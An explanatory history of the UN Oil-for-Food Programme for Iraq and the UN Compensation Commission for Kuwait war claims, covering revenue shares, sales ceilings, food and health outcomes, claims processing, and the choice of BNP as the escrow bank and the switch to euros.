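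The Council wanted the extra money from the compensation cut to pay for "strictly humanitarian projects" for the most vulnerable Iraqis. According to the United Nations press release *Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution 1330 (2000)* (2000), Canada's ambassador wanted a separate escrow account for feeding children and pregnant women. The Council instead put the money into the main account, and Iraq decided what to order with it.

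Percentages were easy to apply, but the UN's costs did not rise in step with Iraq's oil sales. By 2000 the administration account held more than it needed, so the UN kept $200 million there as a reserve and moved $52 million to humanitarian goods. The inspection account continued to receive its share even in the years when no weapons inspectors were working in Iraq. Volcker and colleagues report that in June 2005 the UN took $200 million from the inspection account for Iraq's new development fund and another $20 million to pay Iraq's overdue UN membership dues.

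### The ceiling on sales

The programme ran in phases of about 180 days. Oil sales were at first limited to $2 billion per phase, not counting the oil that covered the Turkish pipeline's fees. After a year, the Secretary-General concluded that this was not meeting Iraqis' needs for food and medicine. The Council raised the limit to $5.256 billion in February 1998 with Resolution 1153, and abolished it in December 1999 with Resolution 1284.

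The Congressional Research Service gives sales figures for each phase, and four of them show how much the price of oil mattered:

| Phase | Ceiling | Barrels (million) | Average price | Sales ($ billion) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| December 1996 – June 1997 | $2 billion | 120 | $17.92 | 2.15 |
| May – November 1998 | $5.256 billion | 308 | $9.83 | 3.03 |
| June – December 2000 | none | 376 | $25.50 | 9.56 |
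| December 2001 – May 2002 | none | 226 | $20.31 | 4.59 |

In the first phase under the higher ceiling, Iraq sold two and a half times as many barrels as at the start of the programme, but its earnings fell $2.2 billion short of the limit because oil prices were low. Two years later it sold 22 per cent more oil and earned more than three times as much. The ceiling would have limited Iraq's earnings in 2000, but in 1998 they were limited by the oil price and the amount Iraq could pump.

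To ease the second constraint, the Council let Iraq spend some of its oil money on the oil industry. It allowed $300 million of spare parts and equipment per phase, then doubled this in March 2000 on the Secretary-General's advice that relief depended on restoring Iraq's ability to export. Iraq was slow to use the money. By the end of January 2001, it had submitted contracts for only $35 million of the $600 million set aside for the phase that ended in December. The final accounts record $4.1 billion for spare parts, while the Congressional Research Service reported that $1.6 billion worth had been delivered by November 2003. The accounts include undelivered orders, which probably explain much of the difference.

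After December 2000, sales fell sharply. Iraq proposed prices that the overseers and the 661 Committee rejected as too low, and in the first eight weeks of the new phase it exported less than it had in a typical month of the previous one. The United Nations estimated the lost revenue at about €2 billion. Resolution 1330 raised the share for Iraqis in the centre and south from 53 to 59 per cent of sales, but because sales fell, the amount dropped from about $5.1 billion in the phase before the change to about $3.3 billion in the phase after it.

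### Why no cash reached the centre and south

Paragraph 8(a) of UN Security Council Resolution 986 let the main account finance only "the export to Iraq" of civilian goods. The account therefore could not pay an Iraqi engineer to install an imported water pump or buy wheat from an Iraqi farmer. When the Council allowed spending on the oil industry, it again excluded "expenses payable in Iraq" (UN Security Council Resolution 1293).

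Inspectors checked imports at the border, but a payment inside Iraq would have gone through Iraqi ministries and banks, and the UN had no comparable way to check what happened to the money.

The rule also made the imports less useful. In November 2000 the Secretary-General reported that the lack of a "cash component", meaning money the programme could spend inside Iraq, had increasingly hampered every sector. Local food was becoming easier to find, but most Iraqis could not afford it. By the following March, Iraq had a surplus of vegetables, fruit and animal products, but the programme could not use the account to buy any of it for the ration.

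In Resolution 1284 the Council asked for arrangements to buy local goods and meet local costs, and it repeated the request in Resolution 1330. It also offered up to €600 million for installing and maintaining oil equipment, including training. Statements in the United Nations press release show broad support for a cash component. The American representative called it essential for all sectors, the British ambassador wanted it throughout Iraq, and Canada's ambassador said he had pushed hard for it in 1999.

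Who would monitor the spending remained unsettled. Lederer (2000) reported for the Associated Press, in *Security Council Approves Six-Month Extension*, that Iraq would get the oil-industry money only if it cooperated with UN monitoring of the spending. In March 2001 UN officials were still reviewing "various possibilities" with Baghdad for the wider cash component, and they planned to send experts to Iraq to work out the oil-industry arrangements. No cash component seems to have started in the centre and south before the war in 2003.

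### The UN-run programme in the north

In the three northern governorates, the Council had less reason to worry about cash because nine UN agencies did the spending, hiring staff, buying goods and carrying out projects. Some of their costs were in dinars, and the United Nations (2003) reported that a sharp rise in the dinar had severely affected their work. When Iraq's bulk purchases of food and medicine included supplies for the north, the UN repaid the main account from the northern account.

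Volcker and colleagues found that the agencies ran a successful food distribution programme and built and repaired vital infrastructure, but also took on work they did not know how to do. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, set out to build a chalk factory, and the World Health Organization set out to build hospitals. The UN Development Programme was responsible for the electricity network but left part of the work to a department at UN headquarters. By May 1999 the programme and the department had spent $19.6 million of the more than $123 million set aside for purchases. The work improved after the UN Development Programme took over the whole project, moved decisions to the northern city of Erbil and opened a purchasing office in Jordan.

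The Office of the Iraq Programme could really control the agencies only through their funds, and the inquiry found that it was reluctant to use this power. The UN could refuse to pay a foreign supplier over a missing certificate, but it advanced money to most of its own agencies based on monthly totals, without asking for receipts.

The north also received less than its 13 per cent share of all oil sales, which would have been about $8.3 billion. The inquiry put spending on goods for the north at $4.7 billion, made up of $2.2 billion that the agencies spent directly, $1.8 billion of Iraq's bulk purchases and $0.7 billion as the north's portion of the oil spare parts. The Congressional Research Service gives $6.1 billion. The two sources evidently count differently, but neither total reaches 13 per cent.

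### The final accounts

By the end of 2004 almost all the money had left the account. Volcker and colleagues summarise its financial statements as follows:

| | $ billion |
|---|---:|
| Oil sales | 64.2 |
| Interest | 3.2 |
| Currency gains | 2.2 |
| **Total income** | **69.6** |
| Humanitarian goods and oil spare parts | 38.5 |
| Compensation Commission | 18.0 |
| Administration | 1.2 |
| Other, including weapons inspection and pipeline fees | 2.0 |
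| **Total spending** | **59.7** |
| Transferred to the Development Fund for Iraq | 9.2 |
| **Balance** | **0.7** |

The $18.0 billion is what the Compensation Commission received, not what it had paid to claimants by then. It is 28 per cent of oil sales, consistent with a share that started at 30 per cent and later fell to 25. The $38.5 billion includes $2.9 billion of goods that suppliers had not yet delivered, so the UN's bank accounts still held $3.5 billion at the end of 2004, although the balance after commitments was $0.7 billion.

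The humanitarian total is lower than the shares would suggest. Benon Sevan, who headed the Office of the Iraq Programme, told the 661 Committee that the programme received 66 per cent of oil sales until December 2000 and 72 per cent afterwards, and that the interest was used to buy more goods (*Statement by Benon V. Sevan*, 2001). Even 66 per cent of the $64.2 billion in oil sales would be $42.4 billion. Most of the gap is money still unspent when the programme ended, which the UN transferred to the Development Fund that held Iraq's oil revenue after the invasion.

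This was partly because Iraq was slow to order. Its plan for the phase that began in December 2000 was two months late. A new Iraqi law had also barred government departments from buying through middlemen, so ministries had to find manufacturers to deal with directly. By the end of January 2001, Iraq had submitted contracts for only $135 million of the $625 million set aside for health in the previous phase. Delays continued even after contracts were approved. In June 2001, Iraq's central bank had yet to request letters of credit for 731 approved contracts worth $1.1 billion, which had been waiting an average of 73 days.

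The United States, and to a lesser extent Britain, also put contracts on hold when they suspected a military use. By May 2002, American holds covered almost $5 billion of goods. The US government said that 90 per cent of contracts went through and that the holds did little harm. Global Policy Forum's *Oil-for-Food Programme*, a page by an advocacy group critical of the sanctions, describes the holds as political obstruction of legitimate purchases.

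By early 2003 the main account was short of money because Iraq had signed too many contracts, against the advice of Sevan's office. The Congressional Research Service puts the escrow account's total holdings at over $10 billion when the war began, but much of that money was collateral for goods on order and some belonged to the other accounts.

### What the UN spent on running it

The $1.2 billion of administrative costs covers only the humanitarian side, since the inspectors and the Compensation Commission had their own budgets. Volcker and colleagues break it down:

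- $506 million for the UN agencies' direct costs, mostly staff;
- $102 million for the agencies' overheads;
- $179 million in fees to the agencies for work on contracts after the invasion in 2003;
- $250 million for the UN Secretariat, including Sevan's office and its staff in Iraq;
- $178 million for bank charges and inspection firms.

The total is less than 2.2 per cent of oil sales, which would have been about $1.4 billion. But the UN took $133 million of the agencies' costs from the northern account and the $179 million in fees from the main account, instead of from the administration account, so money meant for goods paid for administration.

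The UN's financial controller reviewed the agencies' budgets closely, and in 2002 he cut $19 million from a combined request for $155 million. But he answered to no outside body on these budgets. The committee that examines UN spending for the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, never saw them. In 1996 an earlier controller had warned that a senior appointment might prompt that committee to ask for cost estimates for the whole Iraq operation, "which should be avoided".

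The least defensible payments came after the invasion, when the Council asked the UN to amend Iraq's outstanding contracts and Sevan's office offered the agencies 3 per cent of the value of each contract they handled. This would have cost up to $199 million for a few months' work. Officials reduced the rate to 1 per cent, but the agencies still received $66.5 million for work with direct costs of about $14.6 million. The UN Office for Project Services received $19 million for work that cost it $3 million. A percentage fee rises with the value of the contract, but amending a $100 million contract need not take more work than amending a $10 million one.

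The inquiry estimated the overpayment at nearly $49 million, while the agencies put it at no more than $33.8 million. Mark Malloch Brown, who had proposed the 1 per cent rate when he headed the UN Development Programme, admitted that "we did overcharge".

### Food, nutrition and child health

The clearest result was a larger food ration. In the centre and south, Iraq's government distributed it with about 40,000 employees, while about 158 UN staff checked warehouses, markets and ration centres. The ration provided 1,295 kilocalories per person per day in March 1997 and 2,270 by early 2001, against a target of 2,472. In late 2002 it provided about 2,200.

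These figures measure what people received rather than what they ate, and the United Nations noted that poorer families often had to barter part of their ration for other necessities. A UN report of November 2002, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, found that 60 per cent of families depended on the ration for all their household needs.

The evidence on malnutrition is more mixed. In March 2001 the Secretary-General reported steady improvement among young children in the north. In the centre and south, chronic malnutrition had fallen in the towns but risen in the countryside, and the overall rate was higher than in the north. According to a UN fact sheet of November 2003, malnutrition among under-fives in the centre and south was half as common in 2002 as before the programme. The UN was reporting on its own work in both cases, but the earlier report is more credible because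 it included unfavourable findings.

The fiercest dispute was over child mortality. In 1999 UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, published its first nationwide survey of infant and maternal mortality in Iraq since 1991. In the centre and south, it found that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per 1,000 live births in 1984–1989 to 130.6 in 1994–1999. In the north they had fallen from 80.2 to 71.8. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 more children had died than would have if the pre-1990 trend had continued. It had taken precautions against tampering and stood by its results. But household surveys after Saddam Hussein's fall found no rise close to that size, and many researchers now doubt the 1999 figures for the centre and south.

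Even if those figures were right, they would be weak evidence about the programme. The first goods arrived in March 1997, about halfway through the later period, so the survey combines years with and without the programme. The gap between north and south is also a poor test of UN management against Saddam Hussein's, because the two regions differed in other ways. The Congressional Research Service describes the Kurdish north as economically better off, and the UN could spend money locally there.

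*Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, a statement that Volcker's Independent Inquiry Committee issued with its main report in 2005, credits the programme with reversing a deteriorating food crisis and preventing widespread hunger. It is more cautious about deaths, saying that the programme "probably" reduced those from malnutrition, though it also states that "undoubtedly many lives were saved". The increase in the ration strongly supports the finding about hunger. The claim that the programme saved many lives is plausible, but the mortality figures are too disputed to show how many.

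Critics of the sanctions mostly accept that the programme helped, but argue that it was a poor substitute for a working economy. Hans von Sponeck, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Iraq, resigned in 2000 in protest at the sanctions' effect on civilians. Malaysia's ambassador told the Council that December that most Iraqis were struggling to live above subsistence level, that the country's professionals had left, and that a temporary scheme risked becoming permanent. Global Policy Forum objects to slow procedures and to money withheld for reparations. It also lists a 2004 article in which the philosopher Joy Gordon criticised the governments on the 661 Committee for ignoring signs of corruption.

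The two sides are largely using different baselines. The programme brought a large improvement over 1996, when Iraq had almost no lawful export income, but much less than free trade would have brought. The $38.5 billion of goods comes to about $1,600 for each of Iraq's roughly 24 million people, or some 70 cents a day over the years of oil sales. The committee was judging whether the programme relieved hunger under the embargo, and the evidence supports its conclusion. The relief figures do not settle whether the embargo should have lasted so long.

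## 1991–2022: compensation for the invasion of Kuwait

The Compensation Commission received $18.0 billion of the money Iraq earned under the Oil-for-Food Programme, for losses Iraq had caused during its seven months in Kuwait. The only larger share went to goods for Iraqis. The deductions for compensation continued for more than eighteen years after the programme ended, until February 2022.

### Liability and the 30 per cent limit

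In paragraph 16 of Resolution 687, the Security Council held Iraq liable for any "direct" loss, damage or injury that the invasion had caused to foreign governments, nationals and companies, including environmental damage. Iraq accepted the resolution, which gave victims of the invasion a claim on the revenue from all of its oil sales. Lenders got nothing from the account for debts from before the invasion and still had to pursue them through the normal channels.

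The Council asked Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar to design a compensation fund. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19* (1991), he wrote that it needed "constant and reliable" financing that did not depend on court cases in one country after another. He listed five ways to collect the money:

- Iraq could pay a percentage within 30 days of each export.
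- Iraq could deposit estimated sums in an escrow account in advance.
- The fund could take some of the oil and sell it.
- Buyers could pay the fund, which would keep its share and send Iraq the rest.
- Buyers could pay an escrow account, whose agent would divide the money in the same way.

The main account later worked much like the last of these methods, except that Iraq did not receive the remaining money in cash. Pérez de Cuéllar warned that every method would need Iraq's cooperation.

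The Security Council set up the Commission on 20 May 1991 through Resolution 692, by 14 votes to none, with Cuba abstaining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Creates Damages Fund for Billing Iraq* (1991). The Commission's Governing Council in Geneva had the same fifteen member states as the Security Council, but none of them had a veto there.

Ten days later, Pérez de Cuéllar (1991), in *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991*, estimated how much compensation Iraq could afford to pay. He assumed that by 1993 it would again export 2.85 million barrels a day at about $20 each, earning $21 billion a year. Civilian imports would take 48 per cent of this and payments on foreign debt 22 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for compensation. The United States wanted 50 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *50% of Oil Money Asked for Gulf Fund*, 1991).

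Iraq's ambassador, Al-Anbari, objected in the Government of Iraq's *Lettre datée du 7 juin 1991* (1991) that the Secretary-General had applied the income expected in 1993 to 1991 and 1992. Iraq would earn about $13 billion over those two years, less than the $16 billion that the Secretary-General's own estimate implied for civilian imports alone. Al-Anbari asked for five years without deductions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 705 (1991)* (1991), adopted on 15 August, capped deductions at 30 per cent and provided for reviews "from time to time".

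Iraq's objection to the arithmetic had merit. Under the programme's first ceiling, it could sell about $4 billion of oil a year, half of what the Secretary-General thought its civilian imports would cost. His method would have left nothing for compensation at that income, but the Council still took 30 per cent. Iraq did not earn at close to the rate he had forecast until the second half of 2000, and that December the Council cut the share to 25 per cent.

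### Deciding 2.7 million claims

Pérez de Cuéllar described the Commission as a political body that would mainly establish facts, and not as a court. Individuals could not apply to it themselves. Their governments filed for them, and three UN agencies filed for people whom no government could represent. The claims fell into six classes. The UN Compensation Commission publishes the totals, rounded here:

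| Class | Claims for | Number filed | Sought ($ billion) | Awarded ($ billion) | Awarded (% of sum sought) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Having to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 923,158 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 91 |
| B | Serious injury, or a close relative's death | 5,734 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 67 |
| C | Individuals' losses up to $100,000 | 1,738,237 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 45 |
| D | Individuals' losses above $100,000 | 11,915 | 16.5 | 3.3 | 20 |
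| E | Companies and state enterprises | 6,694 | 84.9 | 26.6 | 31 |
| F | Governments and international organisations | 393 | 236.1 | 14.1 | 6 |
| | **Total** | **2,686,131** | **352.5** | **52.4** | **15** |

Nineteen panels of outside experts examined the claims, with a staff that reached more than 300, according to the Commission's final report (Gaffey, 2022, *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*). The Security Council had already settled that Iraq was liable, so a panel only had to decide whether the loss was real, whether it resulted directly from the invasion, and how much it was worth.

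The Governing Council fixed class A amounts at $2,500 for a person and $5,000 for a family, so no one had to value individual losses. Staff entered the claims into computers, grouped similar ones and processed them in bulk. Class C claims could also be processed in bulk. Egypt's central bank filed one consolidated claim covering about 1.24 million claims by Egyptian workers, for $491 million, and the Commission awarded $84 million.

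The panels had to examine the larger claims one by one. They used the first batch of each type to settle the common legal questions and the method of valuation, then applied the answers to later batches. The Governing Council could change the amounts a panel recommended, and nobody could appeal its decisions.

Bulk processing let some errors through. From 2003 the Commission searched for people who had claimed twice and found about $83 million of excess awards in 30,000 claims. It wrote off $30 million, or 0.26 per cent of what it had awarded to individuals. This seems a small loss given how fast the Commission worked. Pérez de Cuéllar had feared that even tens of thousands of individual claims could take a decade or more, but the Commission decided 2.7 million by 2005.

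The environmental claims took longest. Retreating Iraqi troops had set fire to about 700 Kuwaiti oil wells, which burned for almost ten months. Twelve governments sought about $85 billion and received $5.3 billion, mostly for restoration work they had not yet done. At Iraq's request, the Governing Council monitored how Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia spent this money.

### Awards without money, and the order of payment

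The Commission's income depended on Iraqi exports, and until 1996 Iraq refused to export on the UN's terms. Until then the Commission had only a limited sum from the Iraqi assets that states had handed over under Resolution 778. In May 1994 it approved its first payments, about $2.7 million for class B claims (MEES's *UN Compensation Commission Approves First Payments For Gulf War Claimants* (1994)). Later that year the Governing Council approved 53,845 class A claims, but the United Nations (1994) reported that these claimants would have to wait because the fund was short of money. At $2,500 each, they were owed at least $135 million, fifty times the first payment. The Commission kept making awards it could not pay, including $425 million to about 62,000 people in May 1996, the month Iraq signed the memorandum (MEES's *UNCC Awards A Further $425Mn In Claims* (1996)).

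The Governing Council decided in 1994 to pay each successful claimant in classes A, B and C up to $2,500 before paying anyone else. This first phase distributed more than $3 billion to about 1.5 million people. In the second phase, from 1999, claimants in the other classes also began to receive up to $100,000 each. Classes A and C had received their awards in full by September 2000, and the United Nations (2000) put total payments up to then at $8.1 billion. From October 2000, the remaining claimants received up to $5 million each, then further rounds of up to $10 million.

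If the Commission had instead divided each deposit in proportion to the awards, a worker owed $2,500 would have waited until 2022 to be paid in full, along with the oil companies.

### From 30 per cent to zero

| Period | Share of Iraq's oil export revenue | Decision |
|---|---:|---|
| From December 1996 | 30% | Security Council |
| From December 2000 | 25% | Security Council, Resolution 1330 |
| From 2003 | 5% | Security Council, Resolution 1483 |
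| 2015–2017 | none | Governing Council, at Iraq's request |
| 2018 | 0.5% | Governing Council |
| 2019 | 1.5% | Governing Council |
| 2020 to February 2022 | 3% | Governing Council |

The Governing Council had the share of Iraq's oil revenue that went to compensation on its agenda at every session from October 1991, but the Security Council made both reductions before 2014. When the Security Council cut the share to 5 per cent, the Commission still owed most of what it had awarded. According to MEED's *UN reassures Kuwait over Gulf war compensation* (2003), the Commission had paid $16.7 billion of $46.3 billion and expected its income to fall from $3 billion in 2002 to about $600 million in 2003. The Governing Council limited payments to $200 million a quarter.

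The smaller 5 per cent share eventually brought in more money, because Iraq sold oil freely and kept paying for much longer. Oil-for-Food provided $18.0 billion, about a third of the final total, and the post-invasion years provided about $34 billion. In 2010 the Security Council extended the 5 per cent deduction to oil that Iraq gave contractors in place of cash, so that Iraq could not use such payments to reduce the deduction.

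In December 2014 Iraq asked to postpone its deposits for a year because it was fighting Islamic State (Da'esh). Kuwait supported the request, and the Governing Council agreed to it and to two more. By the end, the only claimant left was the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, a state oil company. It had won $14.7 billion in 2000 for lost oil production and sales, the Commission's largest award (UN News (2014)).

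On 13 January 2022 the Commission paid Kuwait the last $629,324,488 (UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation award* (2022)). This completed an award made to Kuwait's state oil company more than 21 years earlier, in 2000, without interest. The Governing Council had promised in 1992 to pay interest after paying the awards themselves, but dropped the plan in 2005, mainly for lack of money. About $50 million of the awards never reached the claimants, mostly because governments could not find them by a 2006 deadline.

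On 9 February, the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision 277* (2022) ended Iraq's deposits immediately. On 22 February, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2621, in which it recognised that Iraq had met its obligations and ended the Commission's mandate. The Governing Council held its last session that December.

### Who paid, and how much say Iraq had

Supporters see the Commission as proof that a state can be made to pay for a war of aggression. In the UN Security Council meeting record *The situation between Iraq and Kuwait* (2022), Ireland's ambassador called it a "unique and effective means for enforcing State responsibility". Gaffey describes it as the first case in which individuals could seek compensation from an aggressor state. Under Oil-for-Food, these claimants did not need Baghdad to approve each transfer.

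This arrangement protected claimants only when there was oil money to divide, and there was almost none until Iraq agreed to sell. After 2003 it also depended on the Iraqi government's willingness to keep paying.

The main objection to the deduction is that it reduced what the account could buy for Iraqi civilians, although Saddam Hussein's government had ordered the invasion. For every dollar the programme spent on goods for Iraq, about 47 cents went to compensation. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq's *What is the UN Compensation Commission* discusses both the amounts paid and how the Commission handled claims. In 2022 Russia's representative called the sanctions "a collective punishment of an entirely innocent people", though he was speaking of the sanctions generally and Russia voted for Resolution 2621.

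The class A awards went largely to migrant workers from poor countries: $819 million to Egyptians, $389 million to Indians, $321 million to Sri Lankans and $240 million to Bangladeshis. It is hard to argue that these workers should have waited for Iraq to recover. But from October 2000 the money went mainly to companies, governments and people with large losses, while Iraq's food ration was still below its target. Kuwait received 78 per cent of all the awards. The case for postponing the deductions, as Iraq had asked in 1991, was much stronger for these later payments, and the cut to 25 per cent went only a small way towards that.

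Iraq's role in the proceedings was limited. The Commission sent it quarterly reports on the claims and invited its comments on classes D, E and F. A panel could show Iraq the file of an unusually large or complex claim and hold a hearing, but usually the panel decided whether Iraq's evidence was necessary. For the environmental claims, the Commission gave Iraq $14 million for technical help. The panels rejected most of the amount claimed, but this is only weak evidence that the awards were right, since governments may have inflated their claims. A fuller defence would have mattered most in the oil sector, where 67 successful claims received $21.5 billion, about two-fifths of the Commission's total awards.

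The deduction also gave about a hundred governments a financial interest in Iraq's exports. When the Council raised the ceiling on sales in 1998, the most the Commission could receive in one phase rose from $600 million to almost $1.6 billion. The Council's stated reason was relief for Iraqis, so it is hard to show that the claimants' interest changed any votes. The claimants also needed the UN to keep control of the oil trade, because they would have lost their way of collecting if it had handed the trade back to Baghdad.

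Kuwait faced this problem in 2003, when the programme was about to close. MEED reported that the UN reassured Kuwait that 5 per cent would go automatically to the Commission from the fund that was to hold Iraq's oil revenue. Resolution 1483 made the share binding on Iraq's next internationally recognised government "and any successor thereto", unless that government and the Governing Council agreed to change it. So governments that had no part in the invasion paid nearly two-thirds of the compensation. At the meeting that closed the Commission, Iraq's foreign minister, Fuad Hussein, asked for protection from future claims.

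## 1996–2002: the bank that held the money and the switch to euros

Until 2003, the money for the Kuwait claims and the money for Iraq's food both passed through the main account at the New York branch of BNP (BNP Paribas from 2000). The account belonged to the UN, and UN lawyers thought the UN could move the money to other banks without Iraq's permission. In practice, Iraq had a large say in which bank held the money, where the UN could invest it and what currency it was in. BNP also worked for companies that bought the oil.

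### How BNP won the contract

During the talks on the memorandum, the UN refused to give Iraq the right to propose the bank. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005), on 20 May 1996, the day the memorandum was signed, Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali's chief of staff asked the French ambassador to suggest a French bank with a New York branch. Two days later, Boutros-Ghali told the ambassador in confidence that Iraq had proposed three French banks, including BNP, but he did not promise to choose one of them.

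Meanwhile, the UN Treasury drew up a list of sixteen large banks for a competition. It left out BNP, whose credit rating was lower than all but one of theirs. When Yukio Takasu, the UN's controller, showed Iraq the list, Iraq replied with four names of its own, including BNP. Takasu then put BNP on a short list of six and told the Secretary-General that it fell below the required rating and was included because Iraq wanted it.

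Four of the six banks submitted proposals. The Treasury ranked Credit Suisse first on all four of its criteria, while BNP came third overall. On 14 June, Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, told Chinmaya Gharekhan, Boutros-Ghali's senior adviser, that choosing a Swiss bank would be a "big mistake". She argued that Swiss banking laws made oversight difficult, that Switzerland was not yet a UN member, and that Saddam Hussein's family kept accounts there. Four days later, Takasu told BNP that it had won.

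The UN's rules required a written reason for passing over the lowest acceptable bidder, and the inquiry could not find one. In December 2004 Boutros-Ghali told the inquiry that he had let Iraq pick from the short list, as a concession to a government that had refused the scheme for years. A month later he said that the United States had opposed a Swiss bank and that the choice was political. The two explanations are consistent, because the other bidders were two Swiss banks and Chase Manhattan, and Gharekhan said that Iraq would not accept an American bank, which left only BNP.

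Suzanne Bishopric of the UN Treasury recalled a technical reason, doubt about whether Credit Suisse could handle letters of credit for oil companies from countries with weak credit. But Credit Suisse had answered that concern in writing, and the Treasury's final comparison does not mention the concern.

Choosing the bank on political grounds was defensible, since the programme could not start without a bank that both Baghdad and Washington would tolerate. But Boutros-Ghali told the Council in November 1996 that he had chosen BNP after "a careful consideration of the proposals received", and did not mention that a better bid had lost. Takasu likewise told the UN lawyer negotiating BNP's contract that the bank had won a competition. The lawyer repeatedly asked for the records but never got them.

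### Billions of dollars in one bank

A bank deposit is in effect a loan to the bank, and the depositor may not get it all back if the bank fails. The UN's investment guidelines therefore capped deposits at any one bank at 10 per cent of the UN's total holdings and 5 per cent of the bank's own capital. They also set a limit of $150 million per bank, and less for banks with weaker ratings. The main account passed $150 million in February 1997, two months after Iraq's first oil exports, and held about $950 million by June.

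That month Bishopric warned her superiors that the UN had too much money in one place. Joseph Connor, the head of UN management, wrote to Iraq, which opposed any change, and the UN did not pursue the matter further that year. In June 1998 Bishopric raised it in Baghdad. Officials at Iraq's central bank seemed to favour using more banks, but said their government had refused for political reasons.

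Bishopric then asked the UN's lawyers whether Iraq had to agree to a new account. They replied in September 1998 that the memorandum required the Secretary-General only to consult Iraq, but that for political reasons he should probably get its consent anyway. The UN followed this advice, which gave Iraq a veto that the memorandum had not. The lawyers' reply does not explain the political reasons, but Iraq could have stopped selling oil, which would have cut off the money for food.

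Around that time, the after-effects of Russia's financial crisis were threatening BNP's credit rating, and over the following year the main account passed $2 billion. Secretary-General Kofi Annan raised the use of other banks with Iraq's foreign minister in September 1999 and again in April 2000. Iraq formally agreed in December 2000, three and a half years after the UN's first request. A year later, the UN's internal auditors wrote that Iraq's refusal to approve other banks did not justify the failure to spread the investments.

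Iraq then sent a list of the banks it would accept. By May 2001 the Treasury had moved more than $2.5 billion and €1.2 billion, none of it serving as collateral, to Deutsche Bank, Banco Bilbao Vizcaya, Crédit Agricole and HypoVereinsbank. The UN had also approved Credit Suisse, the Treasury's first choice in 1996, but had not yet deposited anything there.

The UN had more freedom with the accounts at JP Morgan. From July 2000 it pooled their spare cash with other UN money, which let its Treasury buy longer-term securities and pay lower transaction fees. In December 2000 the programme supplied $4.6 billion of the pool's $6.0 billion. On average, the pool's returns were higher than the market rates the inquiry used for comparison. Iraq objected to adding money from the main account, so the UN kept that money out of the pool.

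Most of the remaining risk came from the collateral, which the UN could move only if another bank issued some of the letters of credit. The UN asked for bids in spring 2001 and found them unsatisfactory in quality and price. A year later it chose Deutsche Bank, and in August 2002 Iraq completed its part of the arrangements and began requesting letters of credit from the bank. In October Deutsche Bank's credit rating fell below the UN's minimum, and the UN dropped the plan before the bank had opened any letters of credit.

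The UN waived its minimum rating in 1996 to let BNP compete, then enforced one in 2002, which kept the collateral at BNP. BNP did not fail and Iraq lost nothing, but for six years the UN exposed money meant to feed Iraqis to a risk that its own guidelines forbade.

### The switch to euros

On 4 October 2000 Iraq asked the UN to open a euro account at BNP so that buyers could pay for oil in euros instead of dollars. The 661 Committee asked the UN Treasury to report on the consequences. In her report of 26 October, Bishopric warned that the change would complicate oil pricing, investments, accounting and the purchase of goods. She estimated that it would cost about $260 million through its effect on oil prices and the lower interest on euro deposits, not counting administrative and legal costs. The committee approved the change on 31 October, less than four weeks after Iraq's request, and the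 first sale in euros took place on 2 November.

The UN converted the share for the accounts at JP Morgan into dollars, so mainly the money for goods in central and southern Iraq stayed in euros. The warning about interest was right at first, as dollars earned on average over 1.3 percentage points more than euros between December 2000 and February 2001. The UN also chose not to hedge, so it had no contracts to protect it if the euro fell. Bishopric explained that the UN generally avoids hedging because it would amount to betting for or against a member state's currency.

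The euro fell a little further and then rose strongly. The programme's accounts record the following, in millions of dollars:

| | 1997–98 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003–04 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Interest | 153 | 233 | 761 | 904 | 609 | 520 | 3,181 |
| Currency gains or losses | | | 78 | −144 | 878 | 1,418 | 2,230 |

Most of the $2.2 billion currency gain was not extra money for Iraq. Suppose a buyer pays €10 million for oil when a euro is worth $0.90, and the UN records $9 million. Iraq orders €8 million of pumps from a German firm. If the euro then rises to $1.10, the deposit is worth $11 million, and the UN records a $2 million gain. But the pumps, which would have cost $7.2 million, now cost $8.8 million. The only real gain is $0.4 million, on the €2 million Iraq has not yet committed.

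Iraq had signed many of its purchase contracts in euros, and their dollar cost rose by $1.6 billion. UN rules did not allow this increase to be subtracted from the gain in the accounts, but subtracting it leaves a net benefit of about $600 million. That is more than Bishopric's estimate of the cost, but it came from a rise in the euro that the committee could not have counted on.

Interest was a larger and steadier source of income. BNP paid the overnight rate between American banks, less a sixteenth of a percentage point, on dollars that the UN could withdraw the next day. Deposits of a month to a year earned slightly less than the London interbank rate. The inquiry found that these returns compared well with market rates. Total interest was high partly because so much money stayed on deposit until Iraq ordered goods or suppliers delivered them. About $750 million of the interest came from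 the account for the northern provinces.

### The buyers' bank

BNP's contract with the UN, signed in September 1996, also let it act as the oil buyer's bank and issue the letter of credit itself. The Independent Inquiry Committee reported in October 2005 that BNP's branches and affiliates issued 2,234 of the programme's 3,120 letters of credit for oil (72 per cent), worth $45.8 billion. In an oil sale, two banks normally promised to pay the main account, but for most of the oil both promises came from the same banking group.

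The inquiry estimated BNP's fees at $173 million or more. About $84 million was for suppliers' letters of credit and $89 million for oil, including $30 million for issuing buyers' letters. The inquiry considered these amounts fair, but was more concerned that many of the buyers were long-standing clients whose business BNP wanted to keep after the programme ended.

Some companies with Iraqi contracts had neither the credit to pay for a tanker of oil nor the expertise to ship it, so they passed the deal to an established trader, who financed it. From late 2000, when Iraq began demanding surcharges (secret payments on top of the official price), such traders financed at least three-quarters of the letters of credit for oil. They often asked BNP to leave their names off the letters, although the UN wanted to know who was buying the oil.

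In December 2001, for example, SOMO signed a contract with a Russian organisation called ACTEC. Iraq had allotted nine million barrels jointly to ACTEC and the Russian Communist Party. According to the UN's records, ACTEC obtained three letters of credit from BNP in Geneva. But according to BNP's own files, Glencore, a large Swiss commodity trader, ordered two of them, and a company related to ACTEC ordered the third.

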